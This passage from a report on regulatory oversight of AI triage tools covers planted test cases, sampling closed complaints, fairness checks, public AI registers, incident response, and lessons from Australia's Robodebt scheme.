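A target for overrides would encourage officials to reject good recommendations, though managers will be tempted to set one. Green criticises official guidance that treats regular disagreement with a tool as a sign of meaningful oversight. He argues that if a tool needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which staff agreed with the tool, since any careless approvals would be among those cases.

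Planted cases measure the reviewer more directly. Suppose a manager puts 40 invented complaints into an official's queue over several months, 20 with a wrong recommendation and 20 with a right one. The official corrects 12 of the wrong recommendations and overturns one of the right ones. If the tool is right 90% of the time on real complaints, a reviewer with those rates would raise accuracy to 91.5%. But with only 20 wrong recommendations in the test, the official's true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the results are more useful for judging the whole team than for appraising one person. Staff should know that the regulator plants cases, and the system must remove each one before anybody contacts a real doctor about it.

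### Fairness at each decision

The best example from a professional regulator is the General Medical Council's Regulatory Fairness programme, which is meant to check how well the GMC controls bias in its decisions. According to the minutes of its April 2025 council meeting, the GMC had identified 21 decision points in its fitness-to-practise process and planned to test two or three areas first to check that the method worked. A shortage of project managers had slowed the programme, which was rated amber, but the GMC still expected to deliver it in 2026.

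Separate tests are worthwhile because small differences accumulate. If one group of doctors is 5% more likely than another to advance at each of four successive stages, it will be about 22% more likely to reach the end, even though none of the four gaps may look alarming on its own.

The minutes do not mention AI, but figures like these would be valuable to any regulator that later buys an AI tool. Without a record of how its staff treated each group beforehand, the regulator could not tell whether the tool had created, widened or reduced a disparity.

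### How many closed files to reread

To find the serious complaints it has missed, a regulator has to reread a random sample of those it closed.

The hypothetical triage tool that sorted 10,000 complaints left 7,400 unflagged, and 200 of those (2.7%) were serious. If the regulator closed all 7,400, a random sample of 300 of them should contain about eight serious complaints. The chance of finding none would be less than one in 3,000.

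Suppose the regulator finds no serious complaints in a sample of 300 files. If *p* is the true share of serious complaints, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. A quick way to get the same answer is to divide three by the number of files in the clean sample.

This is reassuring but far from proof of safety, since 1% of 7,400 is 74 serious complaints. If the sample had contained eight instead, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.2% and 5.2%, or roughly 85 to 385 complaints.

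At 15 minutes a file, one person would need 75 hours, or about two weeks, to read 300 files. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the regulator would need a clean sample of about 3,000 files, which would take 750 hours to read. Many regulators could spare 75 hours but would find it hard to justify 750 every year.

The calculation assumes that the readers recognise every serious complaint. If they catch only 80%, the limit from a clean sample of 300 is about 1.25%. The limit is also much higher for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 files concern midwives and the readers find no serious cases among them, that shows only that the rate for midwives is probably below about 10%.

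The readers should not see the tool's output or the original decision. The regulator can mix in some complaints that it investigated, so that readers do not assume every file is harmless. It should reopen any closed complaint that turns out to be serious. Rereading 300 files tests the review but adds no human involvement to the decisions on the other files, so the ICO's objection to spot checks still applies.

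### What the regulator should publish

Outsiders can check whether these duties are met only if they know which tools a regulator uses. Canada's federal departments must assess the impact of their automated decision systems and publish information about them, and *Preparing for AI* reports that the government has identified around 300 federal AI projects. The impact assessment comes before adoption and could answer Green's two questions. A public register then has to be updated to show what happens after adoption.

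In its AI statement, last changed in May 2026, the Clean Energy Regulator promises to keep a register of its uses of AI, reassess a system after a model update, and pause or stop using a system that misses accuracy thresholds. These promises are useful, but the statement does not give the thresholds, so an outsider could not tell whether the agency had kept the last one.

A professional regulator's entry for a triage tool should list the tool's version, the stage at which staff see its output, the responsible executive and the latest audit results. It might state, for example, that readers found four serious complaints in a random sample of 300 closed complaints, and that the regulator reopened all four. An entry stating only that "AI assists and humans decide" would not show whether staff review the tool's output carefully or approve everything.

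### When the regulator finds an error

Suppose an update causes a summary tool to skip photographs, and a triage officer notices six weeks later. The regulator should act in this order:

1. The executive switches off the tool or returns to the earlier version, and saves the logs.
2. Staff trace every case that the fault could have affected, including investigations and suspensions as well as closures.
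3. People who have not seen the faulty summaries reread those files, starting with the complaints that suggest the greatest danger.
4. The regulator reopens the wrong decisions, tells the professionals and complainants, and lifts any restriction it can no longer justify.
5. It reports the fault to its overseer, publishes what happened and tests the repaired tool before using it again.

If the regulator can tell from its logs that the faulty version summarised 1,900 complaints, and that staff closed 350 of them that included photographs, rereading those 350 would take about 88 hours. Without a record of the model version, the regulator may not know when the fault began and could have to reread months of closures.

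The regulator should not wait for people to come forward. Before it adopts a tool, it should check that its rules allow it to reopen cases on its own initiative.

Switching off the tool is practical only if staff can work without it. Crootof and colleagues warn of "skill fade", the loss of abilities that people no longer use. A regulator could have staff triage some complaints without AI every month. That would preserve their skills and supply fresh evidence of how they decide without the tool.

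### Robodebt

Every layer of responsibility failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, the government used an automated system to pursue hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for debts, many of which they did not owe. The system often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have been earning while on benefits.

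The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Officials could have caught many false debts by contacting people and examining their payslips. But an official who checked only the system's arithmetic would have confirmed those debts, because the error was in the method.

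The failure therefore went well beyond the missing caseworker. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government attributed ultimate responsibility to ministers in the previous government. It also accepted that there were serious failings in the public service and in the checks that should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

Compensating the victims was slow and expensive. They began a class action in 2019, and the government settled it in 2020 with repayments, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. That brought the total cost of repayment and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The commission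 also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

The commission wanted the government to tell people when it makes automated decisions about them and how to challenge the results. It also wanted the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate such systems to be accountable for them, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported. It recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider the legal framework and the auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

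In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney examined whether the reforms would prevent another such disaster. He found better protection for individual rights and some promising but untested measures against systemic harm, though little that addressed the deeper structural causes. A licensing board could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it gave every wrongly suspended nurse an appeal but kept the caseload targets that led its staff to recommend suspending her without reading her file.
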